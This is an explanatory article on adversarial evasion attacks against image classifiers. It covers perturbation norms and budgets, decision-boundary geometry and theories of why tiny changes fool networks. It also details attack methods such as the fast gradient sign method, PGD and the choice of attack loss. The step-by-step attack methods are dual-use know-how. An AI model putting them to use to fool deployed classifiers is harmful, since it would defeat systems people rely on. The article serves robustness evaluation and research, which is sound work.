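# Small bounded attacks that push images across a classifier's decision boundary

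## What is an evasion attack, and what do "boundary" and "bounded" mean?

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and returns a label, such as "stop sign" or "cat". Its makers train it on labelled images until its outputs mostly match those labels, then run it on new images. In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the input to a trained model, but not the model, to cause a wrong output. If the change stays within a stated limit and the model misclassifies the result, the altered image is an adversarial example. The perturbation is the pixel-by-pixel difference between the altered image and the original.

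*Wild Patterns*, a survey by Biggio and Roli (2017), dates the first work on evasion attacks to 2004, when researchers got spam past simple word-weighting filters by making a few changes that left the message readable. Later work on images led to the odd finding that the change can be too small for a person to notice. Whether an attack succeeds depends on how far the image is from the decision boundary, which is the edge of its class's region, and how far the attacker may move it. An attack is "bounded" when there is a limit on that movement.

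### From pixels to a decision boundary

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A grey image of 28 × 28 pixels has 784 brightness values, one per pixel, and a colour image has three values per pixel. Files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 (black) to 255 (white). Researchers divide by 255 so that every value lies between 0 and 1. Each possible image is then a point in a space with one dimension per value.

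A neural network passes this list through layers of arithmetic and outputs one raw score per class, called a logit. It predicts the class with the highest logit. Suppose an image of a dog gets the logits 4.0 for "dog", 2.0 for "wolf" and −1.0 for "cat". The network predicts "dog". The logit margin is the true class's logit minus the largest other logit, which here is 2.0. The margin is positive when the prediction is correct and negative when it is wrong. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the classifier's top two classes tie. It divides the space of images into regions, one per class.

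The boundary distance of an image is the size of the smallest perturbation that changes its predicted class. People easily confuse this distance, which is measured in units of brightness, with the logit margin, which is measured in units of score. Multiplying every logit by ten makes every margin ten times larger but doesn't move the boundary. An image with a large margin can therefore lie close to the boundary if the scores change steeply in some direction.

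### Measuring the change

Researchers commonly use four norms to measure the size of a perturbation. For example, if an attacker changes the grey levels of a three-pixel image from 100, 150 and 200 to 103, 150 and 196, the perturbation is (+3, 0, −4).

A toy classifier gives the original image a margin of 2.0. The margin falls by 0.3 for each level added to the first pixel and by 0.4 for each level taken from the third, and the second pixel has no effect. The attacker's change lowers the margin by 0.9 + 1.6 = 2.5, to −0.5, so the image has crossed the boundary. A smaller change would also have worked. The last column below gives the size at which the two classes tie, beyond which the label flips.

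| Norm | What it measures | Size of (+3, 0, −4) | Boundary distance of the toy image |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | number of values changed | 2 | 1 (third pixel alone) |
| L1 | sum of absolute changes | 7 levels, or 7/255 ≈ 0.027 | 5 levels (third pixel alone) |
| L2 | Euclidean length, √(9 + 16) | 5 levels, or 5/255 ≈ 0.020 | 4 levels (+2.4, 0, −3.2) |
| L-infinity | largest single change | 4 levels, or 4/255 ≈ 0.016 | about 2.9 levels (first and third pixels equally) |

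The norm determines both the size and the appearance of the smallest change that crosses the boundary. Under L1, that change is concentrated in the most sensitive pixel, while under L-infinity it moves every pixel that affects the classifier's output by the same amount. Attacks on real images follow much the same pattern. Biggio and Roli describe L2 and L-infinity attacks as a faint blur over the whole image, and L1 attacks as a scatter of strongly altered pixels, like grains of salt and pepper.

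The budget, ε (epsilon), is the largest perturbation allowed in a stated norm. An L-infinity budget of 4/255 allows each value in the image to change by up to four grey levels. A budget is hard to interpret without the norm and, for most norms, the image size. Shifting every value by one level gives an L-infinity norm of 1/255 for any image, but an L2 norm of about 0.11 for a grey image of 28 × 28 pixels and about 1.52 for a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels.

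One grey level is 0.4% of the way from black to white. On an ordinary screen, a patch at level 128 beside a patch at level 129 looks like a single patch. One level is also the smallest step an 8-bit file can store, so rounding the image to save it removes any perturbation of less than half a level per value.

### Two forms of one problem

The attacker wants the model to be wrong and the perturbation to be small, and these aims conflict. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) presents evasion as a single problem with both objectives. Two families of attack follow from this problem, each turning one of the aims into a constraint. Below, x is the image, y is its true class and δ is the perturbation.

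A fixed-budget attack takes the size as given:

maximise L(x + δ, y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and all values of x + δ between 0 and 1.

Here L is a loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. One common loss is the logit margin with its sign reversed. *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) describes this kind of attack as looking for the greatest confidence in a wrong answer that it can achieve within the budget.

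A minimum-norm attack takes the mistake as given:

minimise ‖δ‖, subject to the predicted class of x + δ not being y, and all values of x + δ between 0 and 1.

On the toy image, with an L2 budget of five levels, the best fixed-budget attack uses all five. It changes the image by (+3, 0, −4) and ends half a point of margin beyond the decision boundary. The minimum-norm attack stops as soon as it has passed four levels. With a budget of three levels, the fixed-budget attack fails because it can lower the margin only to 0.5. Some papers also use "boundary of the feasible region" for the edge of what the budget permits, which is unrelated to the decision boundary.

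A curve links the two forms. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly after an attack of a given budget. An image withstands every attack of budget ε if its boundary distance is greater than ε, and otherwise some perturbation within the budget defeats it. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, accordingly define the robustness-perturbation curve as

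ρ(ε) = the share of test images whose smallest successful perturbation is larger than ε.

Suppose a model misclassifies one of five test images before any attack, which counts as a distance of 0, and the other four have boundary distances of 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.4. The curve starts at 80%, the ordinary accuracy, then drops to 60% at ε = 0.2, 20% at 0.5 and zero at 1.4. An ideal fixed-budget attack gives the height of the curve at one value of ε, and an ideal minimum-norm attack gives the values of ε where it drops.

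Drawing the whole curve therefore takes less computation with a minimum-norm attack. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, notes that an evaluator can run such an attack once, sort the distances and read off the accuracy at every budget. With a fixed-budget attack, the evaluator has to rerun the attack for each ε or search for the smallest budget that works on each image. The guide also advises extending the horizontal axis until accuracy reaches zero.

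Real attacks search step by step and are not guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation, so the distance they return is often longer than the true one and never shorter. The measured curve therefore lies on or above the true curve, and high robust accuracy can result from a strong model or a weak attack. Comparing models at a single budget can also mislead, because their curves may cross. When Scionis and colleagues moved ε away from its usual value on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, 17 defences shifted by at least five places in the L2 ranking.

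Researchers disagree about which form suits a security test. Biggio and Roli call it a misconception that adversarial examples should be minimally perturbed, since an attacker who can perturb the image further will do so to make the wrong answer as confident as possible. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021), which they co-wrote four years later, prefers minimum-norm attacks for evaluation because one run covers every perturbation limit. The two positions can be reconciled. The full set of distances is enough to count how many images fail at a given ε. But an image that has barely crossed the boundary may fall back if the model's owner adjusts a threshold, or if the attacker computed the perturbation on a different model, so an attacker who cannot check the result beforehand has good reason to go further than the minimum.

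### What the attacker wants, knows and touches

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong class, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it outputs a particular one, such as "speed limit" for an image of a stop sign. The chosen class's region can't be closer to the image than the nearest region of any wrong class, so a targeted attack needs a perturbation at least as large as an untargeted one, and usually larger. Biggio and Roli prefer the terms "error-generic" and "error-specific", because older security papers used "targeted" for attacks on particular users or samples.

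In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which show how a small change in each pixel value affects the logits. In a black-box attack, the attacker has only the model's outputs, or no access to the model at all. Biggio and Roli argue that even a "zero knowledge" attacker of an image classifier knows that its inputs are pixels and roughly what sort of images it was trained on. Such an attacker can build a surrogate model, use it to compute a perturbation, and try the perturbed image on the target.

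Researchers measure how much an attack uses the model by counting queries, but they differ on what counts as a query. Scionis and colleagues count each forward pass for the logits and each backward pass for the gradient. A black-box attacker can't run a backward pass on the target, so in that setting a query is one submitted image.

Evasion is also distinct from poisoning, in which the attacker moves the boundary instead of the image by tampering with the training data or the model itself. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, treats the two separately.

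In this literature, "near the boundary" can describe source images, which the attacker wants the model to misclassify, or query points, which the attacker uses only to learn about the boundary. An attacker with many images to choose from may pick source images that already lie close to the boundary, since they need only a small change to cross it. An attacker who sees only the model's labels may instead submit query points that lie almost exactly on the boundary, because the label flips there and the pattern of flips reveals the boundary's shape.

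### Two discoveries in 2013

Both forms of the problem date from the same year, but from groups with different aims. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013; posted online in 2017) came from computer security, where many hoped that classifiers with curved boundaries would resist evasion. Two of the co-authors, Šrndić and Laskov, had attacked a detector of malicious PDF files that used such a classifier earlier that year. Their most aggressive strategy, which suited linear classifiers, had worked on only 0.025% of the malicious files. The attack in the joint paper instead followed the gradient of the classifier's own score downhill, from "malicious" towards "legitimate", within a maximum distance from the original. It used this fixed-budget form because a defender can stop an attack that only just crosses the boundary by moving the decision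 threshold slightly.

The group first tried the method on handwritten digits, against a linear support vector machine trained on 100 images. This kind of classifier separates two classes with the widest possible gap. They changed a "3" in steps of ten grey levels, up to a total of 5,000, until the machine classified it as a "7", although it hardly looked like one. This bound was loose, since 5,000 levels are enough to turn about twenty of the image's 784 pixels from black to white.

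On PDF files, where the attacker could only add keywords, five to ten additions almost always got a malicious file past a linear support vector machine. Small neural networks seemed much harder to evade, but this was because the search stalled far from the boundary, where their score was too flat for the gradient to give a direction. Adding a term that pulled the file towards typical legitimate ones made the attack work on the networks too. The attack was also nearly as effective when the attacker used a surrogate trained on 100 files as when they had full knowledge of the target.

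In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) studied deep networks for recognising images and coined the term "adversarial examples". They used the minimum-norm form, looking for the smallest L2 change that would produce a chosen wrong class while keeping every pixel value valid. The changes they found were almost invisible, and some of the resulting images also fooled other networks. According to Biggio and Roli, they wanted to see which features the networks had learned, rather than to study security, and had expected that changing the label would take a visible change to the background or the object's shape.

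## Why can a change too small to see be enough?

Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial examples sit in rare, isolated pockets of image space. Most later explanations start from the fact that an image has so many values that changes too small to notice in any one of them can add up to a large change in the classifier's score. This total change is easy to calculate exactly for a classifier with a flat boundary. Researchers still disagree about how much of this explanation holds for deep networks and what else must be true of them.

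### The distance to a flat boundary

A linear classifier for two classes multiplies each of the image's n values by a fixed weight, then adds up the products and a constant:

s(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b = w·x + b.

Let the score s(x) be the logit margin, which is positive when the classifier picks the true class. The boundary is the flat surface where s(x) = 0. A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ for any image, so the attacker needs the smallest δ for which w·δ = −s(x).

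Under an L2 budget, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality caps the change in score at ‖w‖₂‖δ‖₂, and δ reaches the cap only if it points straight along the weights or straight against them. Therefore

L2 boundary distance = s(x) / ‖w‖₂.

Under an L-infinity budget of ε, the best the attacker can do is to lower every value that has a positive weight by ε and raise every value that has a negative weight by ε. All the terms then push the same way, and the score falls by ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|), which is ε times the L1 norm of the weights. Therefore

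L-infinity boundary distance = s(x) / ‖w‖₁.

Both formulas assume that no value reaches 0 or 1 before the image gets to the decision boundary. They reproduce the toy image's distances of 4 levels in L2 (2.0/0.5) and about 2.9 in L-infinity (2.0/0.7).

A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. Suppose every weight is 0.01 in size, some positive and some negative, and the score is 3. Turning any single value from black to white moves the score by only 0.01.

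| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| L1 norm of the weights | 150,528 × 0.01 | 1,505 |
| L2 norm of the weights | √150,528 × 0.01 | 3.88 |
| L-infinity boundary distance | 3 / 1,505 | 0.002, or half a grey level |
| L2 boundary distance | 3 / 3.88 | 0.77 |
| Typical effect on the score of random-sign noise of size 0.002 | 0.002 × 3.88 | 0.008 |

An 8-bit file can't store half a level, but changing every value by one full level lowers the score by 5.9. That moves the image across the decision boundary, about as far into the wrong region as it was inside the right one.

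Ordinary noise is much less harmful because it moves each value up or down at random, so most of the pushes cancel. Their total grows with the square root of n instead of with n (last row of the table). For the same shift per value, an attack therefore moves the score √150,528, or about 388, times as far as noise typically does. Noise would have to shift every value by 197 grey levels to typically move the score by 3, and that would destroy most of the picture.

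The example assumes a score of 3, which is tiny for weights that can produce a gap of 1,505 between the lowest-scoring and highest-scoring images. Suppose instead that two classes differed by a visible amount in every pixel and that the weights aligned with that difference. The score would then grow with the number of pixels, just as the attack's effect does, and larger images would be no easier to attack. High dimension therefore explains how small changes add up, but not why real images' scores are so small compared with what the weights allow.

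### Does the argument carry over to deep networks?

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) put forward the linear argument in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* and claimed that it also covers neural networks. Deep networks are nonlinear, but designers build them from parts that behave linearly over wide ranges because this makes them easier to train. Near any given image, such a network therefore acts roughly like a linear classifier whose weights are the gradient of the network's score.

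To test this, they used the fast gradient sign method, which changes every value by ε in a single step, up or down depending on the sign of the gradient. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with ε = 0.25, the error of a shallow linear classifier rose to 99.9%. A neural network got 89.4% of the altered digits wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. A change of a quarter of the brightness range is easy to see, although the digits stay readable. The method needed a much smaller change on photographs. In the example they printed, a change of one grey level was enough to alter the answer of GoogLeNet, a large image network. They also trained the digit network on images with added random noise of size ε. It still got 86.2% of the attacked digits wrong, as one would expect if random changes cancel out.

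In practice, though, several small gradient steps make a better attack than one large step, as Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) point out in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. If networks were linear around each image, one step would already be the best possible attack, so the best direction must change along the way.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) calculated how much farther an image must move to cross the boundary in a random direction than in the shortest one. In a space of n dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to the weights, so reaching a flat boundary that way takes about √n times the shortest distance, or 300 instead of 0.77 in the example above. If the attacker can choose the best direction within a random subspace of m dimensions, the factor drops to √(n/m). They showed that these factors roughly hold for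 curved boundaries too, provided the curvature is small. Fawzi and co-authors (2018) later measured the boundary near images and found it flat in almost all directions. A network can therefore classify very noisy images correctly and still fail under a faint perturbation chosen by an attacker.

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, studied the exceptional directions in which the boundary is close. They took 100 CIFAR-10 test images that their networks classified correctly. For each image they searched for the nearest boundary point, then for the nearest one in a direction at right angles to the first, and so on for up to 50 directions. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly. On ordinarily trained networks, the perturbations became noticeable to the eye only after about the fiftieth direction. The boundary also mostly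 stayed close in random mixtures of these directions, which is evidence against the idea that misclassified images lie in isolated pockets.

It is also hard to explain by pure linearity. A linear classifier with ten classes has at most nine flat boundaries around any one region, so a search like this would find no more crossings after nine directions. The boundaries of real networks must bend, and Paiton and colleagues found more curvature in the close directions than in random ones. Training on adversarial examples made the boundary flatter and more distant, and the training method mattered more than the network's design.

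Fifty directions cover only a small part of a 3,072-dimensional space. The group also left out sampled directions that went beyond valid pixel values before reaching the boundary, which made up as much as 60% of the sample for the ordinary network. The boundary was probably farther away in those directions, so it may lie somewhat farther off between the measured directions than the results suggest.

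### Would any classifier have this problem?

Some theorists argue that the details of the network hardly matter. In many high-dimensional spaces, nearly all points lie close to any set that takes up a fair share of the space, a property mathematicians call concentration of measure. *Adversarial Spheres* (Gilmer et al., 2018) applied this idea to an artificial problem in which the two classes are concentric spheres. If a classifier mislabels even a small share of the points on one sphere, most of the other points on that sphere lie near an error.

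Shafahi and colleagues proved a similar result for images, treated as points in the cube of all possible pixel values. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, restate it with a correction. Take any classifier that gives a class less than half of the cube. The share of that class's images that the classifier gets wrong, either at once or after a perturbation of L2 length ε, is at least

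1 − U · e^(−πε²) / (2πε).

U is the class's highest density in the cube, and equals 1 if its images are spread evenly. With U = 1 and ε = 1, the share is at least 99.3%. The number of pixels doesn't appear in the formula, so the same ε allows a smaller change per pixel in larger images. In a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, an L2 length of 1 comes to about two thirds of a grey level per colour value.

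Real images are far from evenly spread. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues fitted a box around each class in three collections: photographs of vegetable seeds, photographs of food, and AI-generated pictures sorted by the program that made them. They wrote the volume of the box as e^(−λn). For the seeds, the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32 × 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 × 96, so the classes fill a rapidly shrinking fraction of the cube. As the volume shrinks, U rises to match, and the guarantee fails. With the 96 × 96 figures, it covers only perturbations with an L2 length of about 160 or more, in a cube whose longest diagonal is 166. The estimates are rough, because the group had to turn a few hundred originals per class into at least 30,000 images by rotating, cropping and filtering them. Still, the required length is so large that better estimates are unlikely to make the guarantee apply to small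 perturbations.

Larger images were still easier to attack. The group trained networks on the same pictures at several resolutions, with and without defences, and compared the most robust network at each resolution. They recorded the mean squared change per value that was enough to make a network misclassify 90% of the images it had classified correctly. The table gives the square root of this figure in grey levels.

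| Pictures and network | 64 × 64 | 400 × 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Food, most robust network | 4.5 levels | 1.9 levels |
| Food, ordinary ResNet-50 without a defence | 0.9 levels | 0.3 levels |
| AI-generated, most robust network | 2.2 levels | 0.4 levels |

The total L2 length increased instead, from 2.0 to 5.2 for the most robust food networks, because the larger images have 39 times as many pixels. If images were evenly spread, the formula would put that length below 1 at both sizes. So these theorems don't identify what makes large images more fragile per pixel, and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is the data or the design of the networks.

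*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, also concludes that the sphere result probably can't explain practical adversarial examples by itself. A robust classifier may exist but be hard to find with current algorithms. Human vision is some evidence that one exists, since people still see the right object in these altered images.

### What training does to the boundary

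If robust classifiers are possible, ordinary training must be producing fragile ones. Tanay and Griffin (2016) argue that it tilts the boundary so that it lies close to the images. Suppose cats measure about +1 on a feature x₁ and dogs about −1, while a second feature, x₂, is close to 0 for all of them. The score x₁ separates the two classes, and a typical cat is at a distance of 1 from the boundary. The score x₁ + 10x₂ separates real cats and dogs almost as well, but now the cat is only 1/√101 ≈ 0.1 from the boundary. As long as x₂ barely varies in the training images, both scores fit them about equally well, so training does little to favor the first.

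The 150,528-value example assumed that real images get small scores compared with what the weights allow. Tilting explains why they do, since much of the weight lies along directions in which real images hardly vary.

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) give a related account for deep networks, called the "dimpled manifold". Natural images form a thin sheet of few dimensions in the space of all possible images. In their view, training first pulls the boundary close to the whole sheet, then pushes shallow dimples into it, just deep enough to leave each training image on its correct side. The shortest path across the boundary leads straight off the sheet, where there are no natural images, which would explain why perturbations look like noise. Salvatore and colleagues object, citing a 2019 finding by Stutz and colleagues that adversarial examples also exist on the sheet, so leaving it can't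 explain all of them.

In both accounts, the perturbation is an accident of training and need not resemble anything in the class it imitates. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued the opposite in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They proposed that images contain patterns that are truly associated with a class, but that people don't notice them and a small perturbation can reverse them. A network trained only to be accurate will use these fragile patterns along with sturdier ones.

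They tested this by training on relabelled adversarial examples:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way.
2. Take a training image, say of a dog, and perturb it slightly until the network answers "cat".
3. Label the altered image "cat", although to any person it still shows a dog.
4. Do this for the whole training set, and train a new network on the result.
5. Test the new network on ordinary, unaltered images with their correct labels.

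The new network did far better than chance, although its training labels looked wrong to a human. In one version, the group perturbed all the images in each class toward the same wrong class, so their visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer. The new network still beat chance, so it must have learned about real cats from the perturbations.

Szegedy and colleagues had noticed that an adversarial example made for one network often works on another. Fragile features would explain this too, because networks trained on similar images would pick up the same patterns. The experiment shows that some perturbations carry real information about the class they imitate, but it can't show that all do. Salvatore and colleagues object that robust networks do more than ignore certain features, because the entire region such a network assigns to a class spans far fewer dimensions.

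### Measuring the regions and the boundary

Salvatore and colleagues base that objection on their own measurements. For each class, they consider every input to which a network gives more than 90% probability of belonging to the class, whether or not the input is recognizable. They sample this region by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the probability passes 90%. They then estimate how many dimensions the samples span with the participation ratio, (Σλ)²/Σλ², where each λ is now the variance of the samples along one of their principal directions. The ratio ranges from 1, when all the variance lies in one direction, to the full number of dimensions, when the variance is equal in every direction.

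In an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, the region of inputs assigned to a class spans over 130,000 of the 150,528 dimensions, while natural images of a class span about 20. CLIP, a model that matches images to text, also had high-dimensional regions, and the region for a meaningless string of letters spanned about as many dimensions as the region for "a photo of a bedroom". The researchers conclude that a class region extending in nearly every direction must pass close to any image. Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had regions of fewer dimensions, but even the most robust network's regions had about 250, compared with about 10 for natural images.

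The correlation is suggestive, but the sampling method produces some of it. Each search starts from a different noise image and stops as soon as it enters the region. If the region is close, the samples end up almost as scattered as the noise they started from, so a high dimension count partly reflects how near the region was. The simplified model, which treats the region as an ellipsoid, also predicts changes large enough to see. For images the size of CIFAR-10's, it puts a random point at a squared distance of about 50 from a region of full dimension, which is a change of about 32 grey levels per value.

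Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, measure the extent of the surface between the regions. They call this extent "volume", though it would be a length if images had two values and an area if they had three. They draw 100,000 random points and count how many lie close enough to the boundary for a one-step attack with ε between 0.0003 and 0.003 to cross it. They can estimate the boundary's extent from this count because a 1939 formula by the mathematician Hermann Weyl implies that the volume of a thin layer around a surface is nearly proportional to the surface's extent. They take these measurements separately around training images and around boundary points that lie on straight lines between images of different classes.

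Burfitt and colleagues applied the method to small networks for digits, clothing pictures and CIFAR-10, varying the rate of dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training to prevent overfitting. In convolutional networks, the type designed for images, the boundary near the training images was smallest at or slightly below the dropout rate that gave the best test accuracy. The boundary between classes mostly grew as dropout increased. In simpler, fully connected networks, the pattern depended on the data set and even the training algorithm. The abstract's claim that volume is "inversely proportional" to accuracy is stronger than these results support. They also didn't measure robust accuracy, and a small boundary can still pass close to every image, so their findings bear more on ordinary accuracy than on evasion.

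### Where the explanations agree and where they conflict

Local linearity explains how thousands of small changes add up, and tilting explains why the score they have to overcome is so low. Curvature explains why repeated steps work better than a single one and why the boundary is close in many directions at once. Tilting, dimples and very large class regions could all have the same cause, since ordinary training images give a network almost no information about the directions in which natural images don't vary.

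The explanations differ most on whether the problem can be avoided. If concentration of measure were the whole cause, no choice of network or training method would help, but the tiny volume that real classes occupy is evidence against that. The other explanations allow for a robust classifier but differ on how much accuracy it would lose. Straightening a tilted boundary should reduce accuracy only a little, because the tilt did little to separate real images, while giving up fragile features should reduce it more, because those features help to classify unaltered images correctly.

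The two explanations also differ on what a perturbation contains. If it were only a step off the sheet of natural images, a network trained on relabelled adversarial examples should learn nothing useful about real ones. Ilyas and colleagues found that such a network does learn something useful, which favours the fragile-features explanation, at least for the perturbations they used. A network could still have both weaknesses, with some perturbations exploiting real patterns and others exploiting only the parts of the boundary that natural images leave unconstrained.

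The effect of image size fits the tilting explanation better than the concentration one. As resolution rises, natural images fill a smaller share of the space, which is why the concentration theorems stop applying. It also means there are more directions in which images hardly vary, so training has more ways to tilt the boundary towards the images.

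## How does an attacker cross the boundary within a fixed budget?

The boundary may lie close to an image in many directions, but an attacker still has to find one. A white-box attacker can do this with little computation, because one backward pass through the network gives the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value. Most fixed-budget attacks use this gradient to increase the loss while staying within the budget. They differ in how many steps they take, how long the steps are and which loss they use. A poor choice of any of these can make a weak model look robust.

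### From one step to many

The fast gradient sign method spends the whole budget in one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

Here ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values, and "sign" turns each entry into +1, −1 or 0. For a flat boundary, this attack is the best possible under an L-infinity budget. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on a linear model that classified handwritten 3s and 7s with an error of 1.6%. With ε = 0.25, the attack raised the error to 99%.

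The gradient of a deep network changes as the image changes, so in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio repeated the step. Each time, they moved every pixel value by one grey level, clipped the result to keep it within ε of the original, and recomputed the gradient. With ε in grey levels, they took the smaller of 1.25ε and ε + 4 steps, so a budget of eight levels gets ten steps. This is enough to reach the edge of the budget without much computation.

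Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made a closely related method the usual test of robustness. It is called projected gradient descent, or PGD, although it climbs the loss, because climbing the loss is the same as descending its negative. Under an L-infinity budget it works as follows:

1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original image x.
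2. Compute the gradient at the current point and move every value by a step size α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
3. Bring each value that has moved more than ε from its original back to that limit, and bring each value below 0 or above 1 back to the valid range.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a set number of iterations.

If step 2 takes pixel i to the value zᵢ, then step 3 replaces it with

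min(max(zᵢ, xᵢ − ε, 0), xᵢ + ε, 1).

With a budget of eight grey levels, a pixel that starts at level 250 can fall to 242 but rise only to 255. The ε-ball is the set of points within ε of the original, and step 3 projects the image onto the part of that ball that contains valid images. Under an L2 budget, the attack moves along the gradient itself instead of its sign. If the perturbation δ grows longer than ε, the projection shortens it by multiplying every entry by ε/‖δ‖₂.

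### A one-pixel example

Suppose an image has a single pixel, with value x, and the classifier is right as long as its logit margin is positive:

g(x) = 10(x − 0.2)² − 0.05.

The original pixel is black, so x = 0 and the margin is 0.35. The budget is 0.4, and since the pixel can't go below 0, the attacker can choose any value from 0 to 0.4. The margin is negative between about 0.129 and 0.271, so a perturbation that uses less than a third of the budget can succeed. The table shows what happens when the attack starts from the original pixel and uses −g as its loss.

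| Attack | Values of x after the start | Margin g(x) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One full step of 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.35 | fails |
| Steps of 0.1 | 0.1, then 0.2 | 0.05, then −0.05 | succeeds |
| Steps of 0.3 | 0.3, 0, 0.3, 0 and so on | 0.05, 0.35, 0.05, 0.35 and so on | never succeeds |

At x = 0 the slope of g is −4. If g were a straight line, the full step would lower the margin to 0.35 − 1.6 = −1.25. But g curves upwards, so the full step jumps over the wrong-class region and lands where the margin is 0.35 again. A step of 0.3 also jumps over it, and the gradient then sends the pixel back to where it started. Two steps of 0.1 reach the wrong-class region and a thousand steps of 0.3 do not, so the number of iterations is a poor measure of an attack's strength.

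A single full step failed with the larger budget but would have succeeded with a budget of 0.2, even though the larger budget allows every change the smaller one does. When a real attack does worse with a larger budget, the cause must likewise be the way it searches.

A random start helps here because about 35% of the permitted values are already in the wrong region. This is unlikely with real images, since random noise rarely changes a network's prediction. Random starts are still useful for real images because different runs end at different points. An evaluator can restart the attack many times and count the image as misclassified if any run succeeds.

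### How much do the extra steps gain?

Mądry and colleagues compared the methods on a CIFAR-10 network they had trained on adversarial examples. They used a budget of eight grey levels and PGD steps of two levels.

| Attack | Accuracy of the network |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |

Testing with only the one-step method would have overstated the network's robust accuracy by at least ten points. The gap was smaller on the MNIST network, where the attack budget was 0.3. That network's accuracy was 95.6% under the one-step method, 93.2% under 40 steps of PGD, and 89.3% under 100 steps of PGD with 20 restarts.

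Madry et al. ran PGD from 100,000 random starts around each of several images. The runs ended at many points that were far apart, but the final losses were almost the same. They therefore conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD, though they acknowledged that isolated points with a much higher loss could exist.

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) later tested these two networks with a stronger set of attacks. Robust accuracy was three points below the reported figure on CIFAR-10 and about one point below on MNIST, so the conjecture was nearly right for the networks that had prompted it. PGD failed almost completely on some other defences. Croce and Hein traced its failures to the loss and the fixed step size, two settings that most users didn't change.

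### Why the loss matters

Most PGD attacks use the cross-entropy loss, which is also the usual loss for training classifiers. It is −log p_y, where p_y is the probability that the network gives the true class. With z for the logits, its gradient is

(p_y − 1)∇z_y + Σ pᵢ∇zᵢ, summed over the wrong classes i.

If the network is almost certain of the right answer, p_y is close to 1 and every other pᵢ is close to 0, so every term in the gradient is nearly zero. The attack uses only the gradient's sign, so a small gradient still works. But computers store numbers with limited precision, and when an entry rounds to exactly zero, it has no sign and the attack leaves that pixel unchanged.

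This happens easily with the image of a dog, whose logits are 4, 2 and −1 for "dog", "wolf" and "cat". Multiplying all three by 100 doesn't move the boundary, but it lowers the probability of "wolf" from 12% to about 10⁻⁸⁷, too small for the usual 32-bit format to hold.

| Loss | Formula | Logits 4, 2, −1 | Logits 400, 200, −100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −log p_y | 0.13 | 0 after rounding |
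| Logit margin, sign reversed | largest wrong logit − z_y | −2 | −200 |
| Difference of logits ratio | (largest wrong logit − z_y) / (largest logit − third-largest logit) | −0.4 | −0.4 |

The logit-margin loss, which Carlini and Wagner introduced in 2017, becomes positive exactly when the image crosses the decision boundary. It keeps a useful gradient when the network is confident, but its size still depends on the scale of the logits, and Croce and Hein point out that extreme scaling could in principle cause trouble here too. They proposed the difference of logits ratio (DLR). Multiplying all the logits by a positive number or adding a constant to them doesn't change the DLR. For a correctly classified image, it lies between −1 and 0. Its denominator also favours points where the top two classes are close together and the third is far behind, as happens near the boundary between two classes.

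Croce and Hein used PGD to attack a CIFAR-10 defence by Atzmon and colleagues (2019). With the cross-entropy loss, almost every entry of the gradient was exactly zero, and PGD was largely ineffective. Dividing the logits by a constant made the same attack work.

They then compared the losses on 43 networks trained to resist L-infinity attacks. With the best standard version of PGD, the average robust accuracy was 54.8% under cross-entropy, 50.4% under the logit margin and 50.5% under DLR. Although the logit margin and DLR were similar on average, on individual networks the logit margin left robust accuracy up to 21 points higher than DLR did, and never more than five points lower. For networks trained against L2 attacks, the choice of loss made little difference.

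### Choosing the step size automatically

A long step can jump over the wrong-class region, as in the one-pixel example, while a short one may not get far enough. Croce and Hein's version of PGD, Auto-PGD, starts with long steps and shortens them when they stop improving the attack. The user chooses only the number of iterations.

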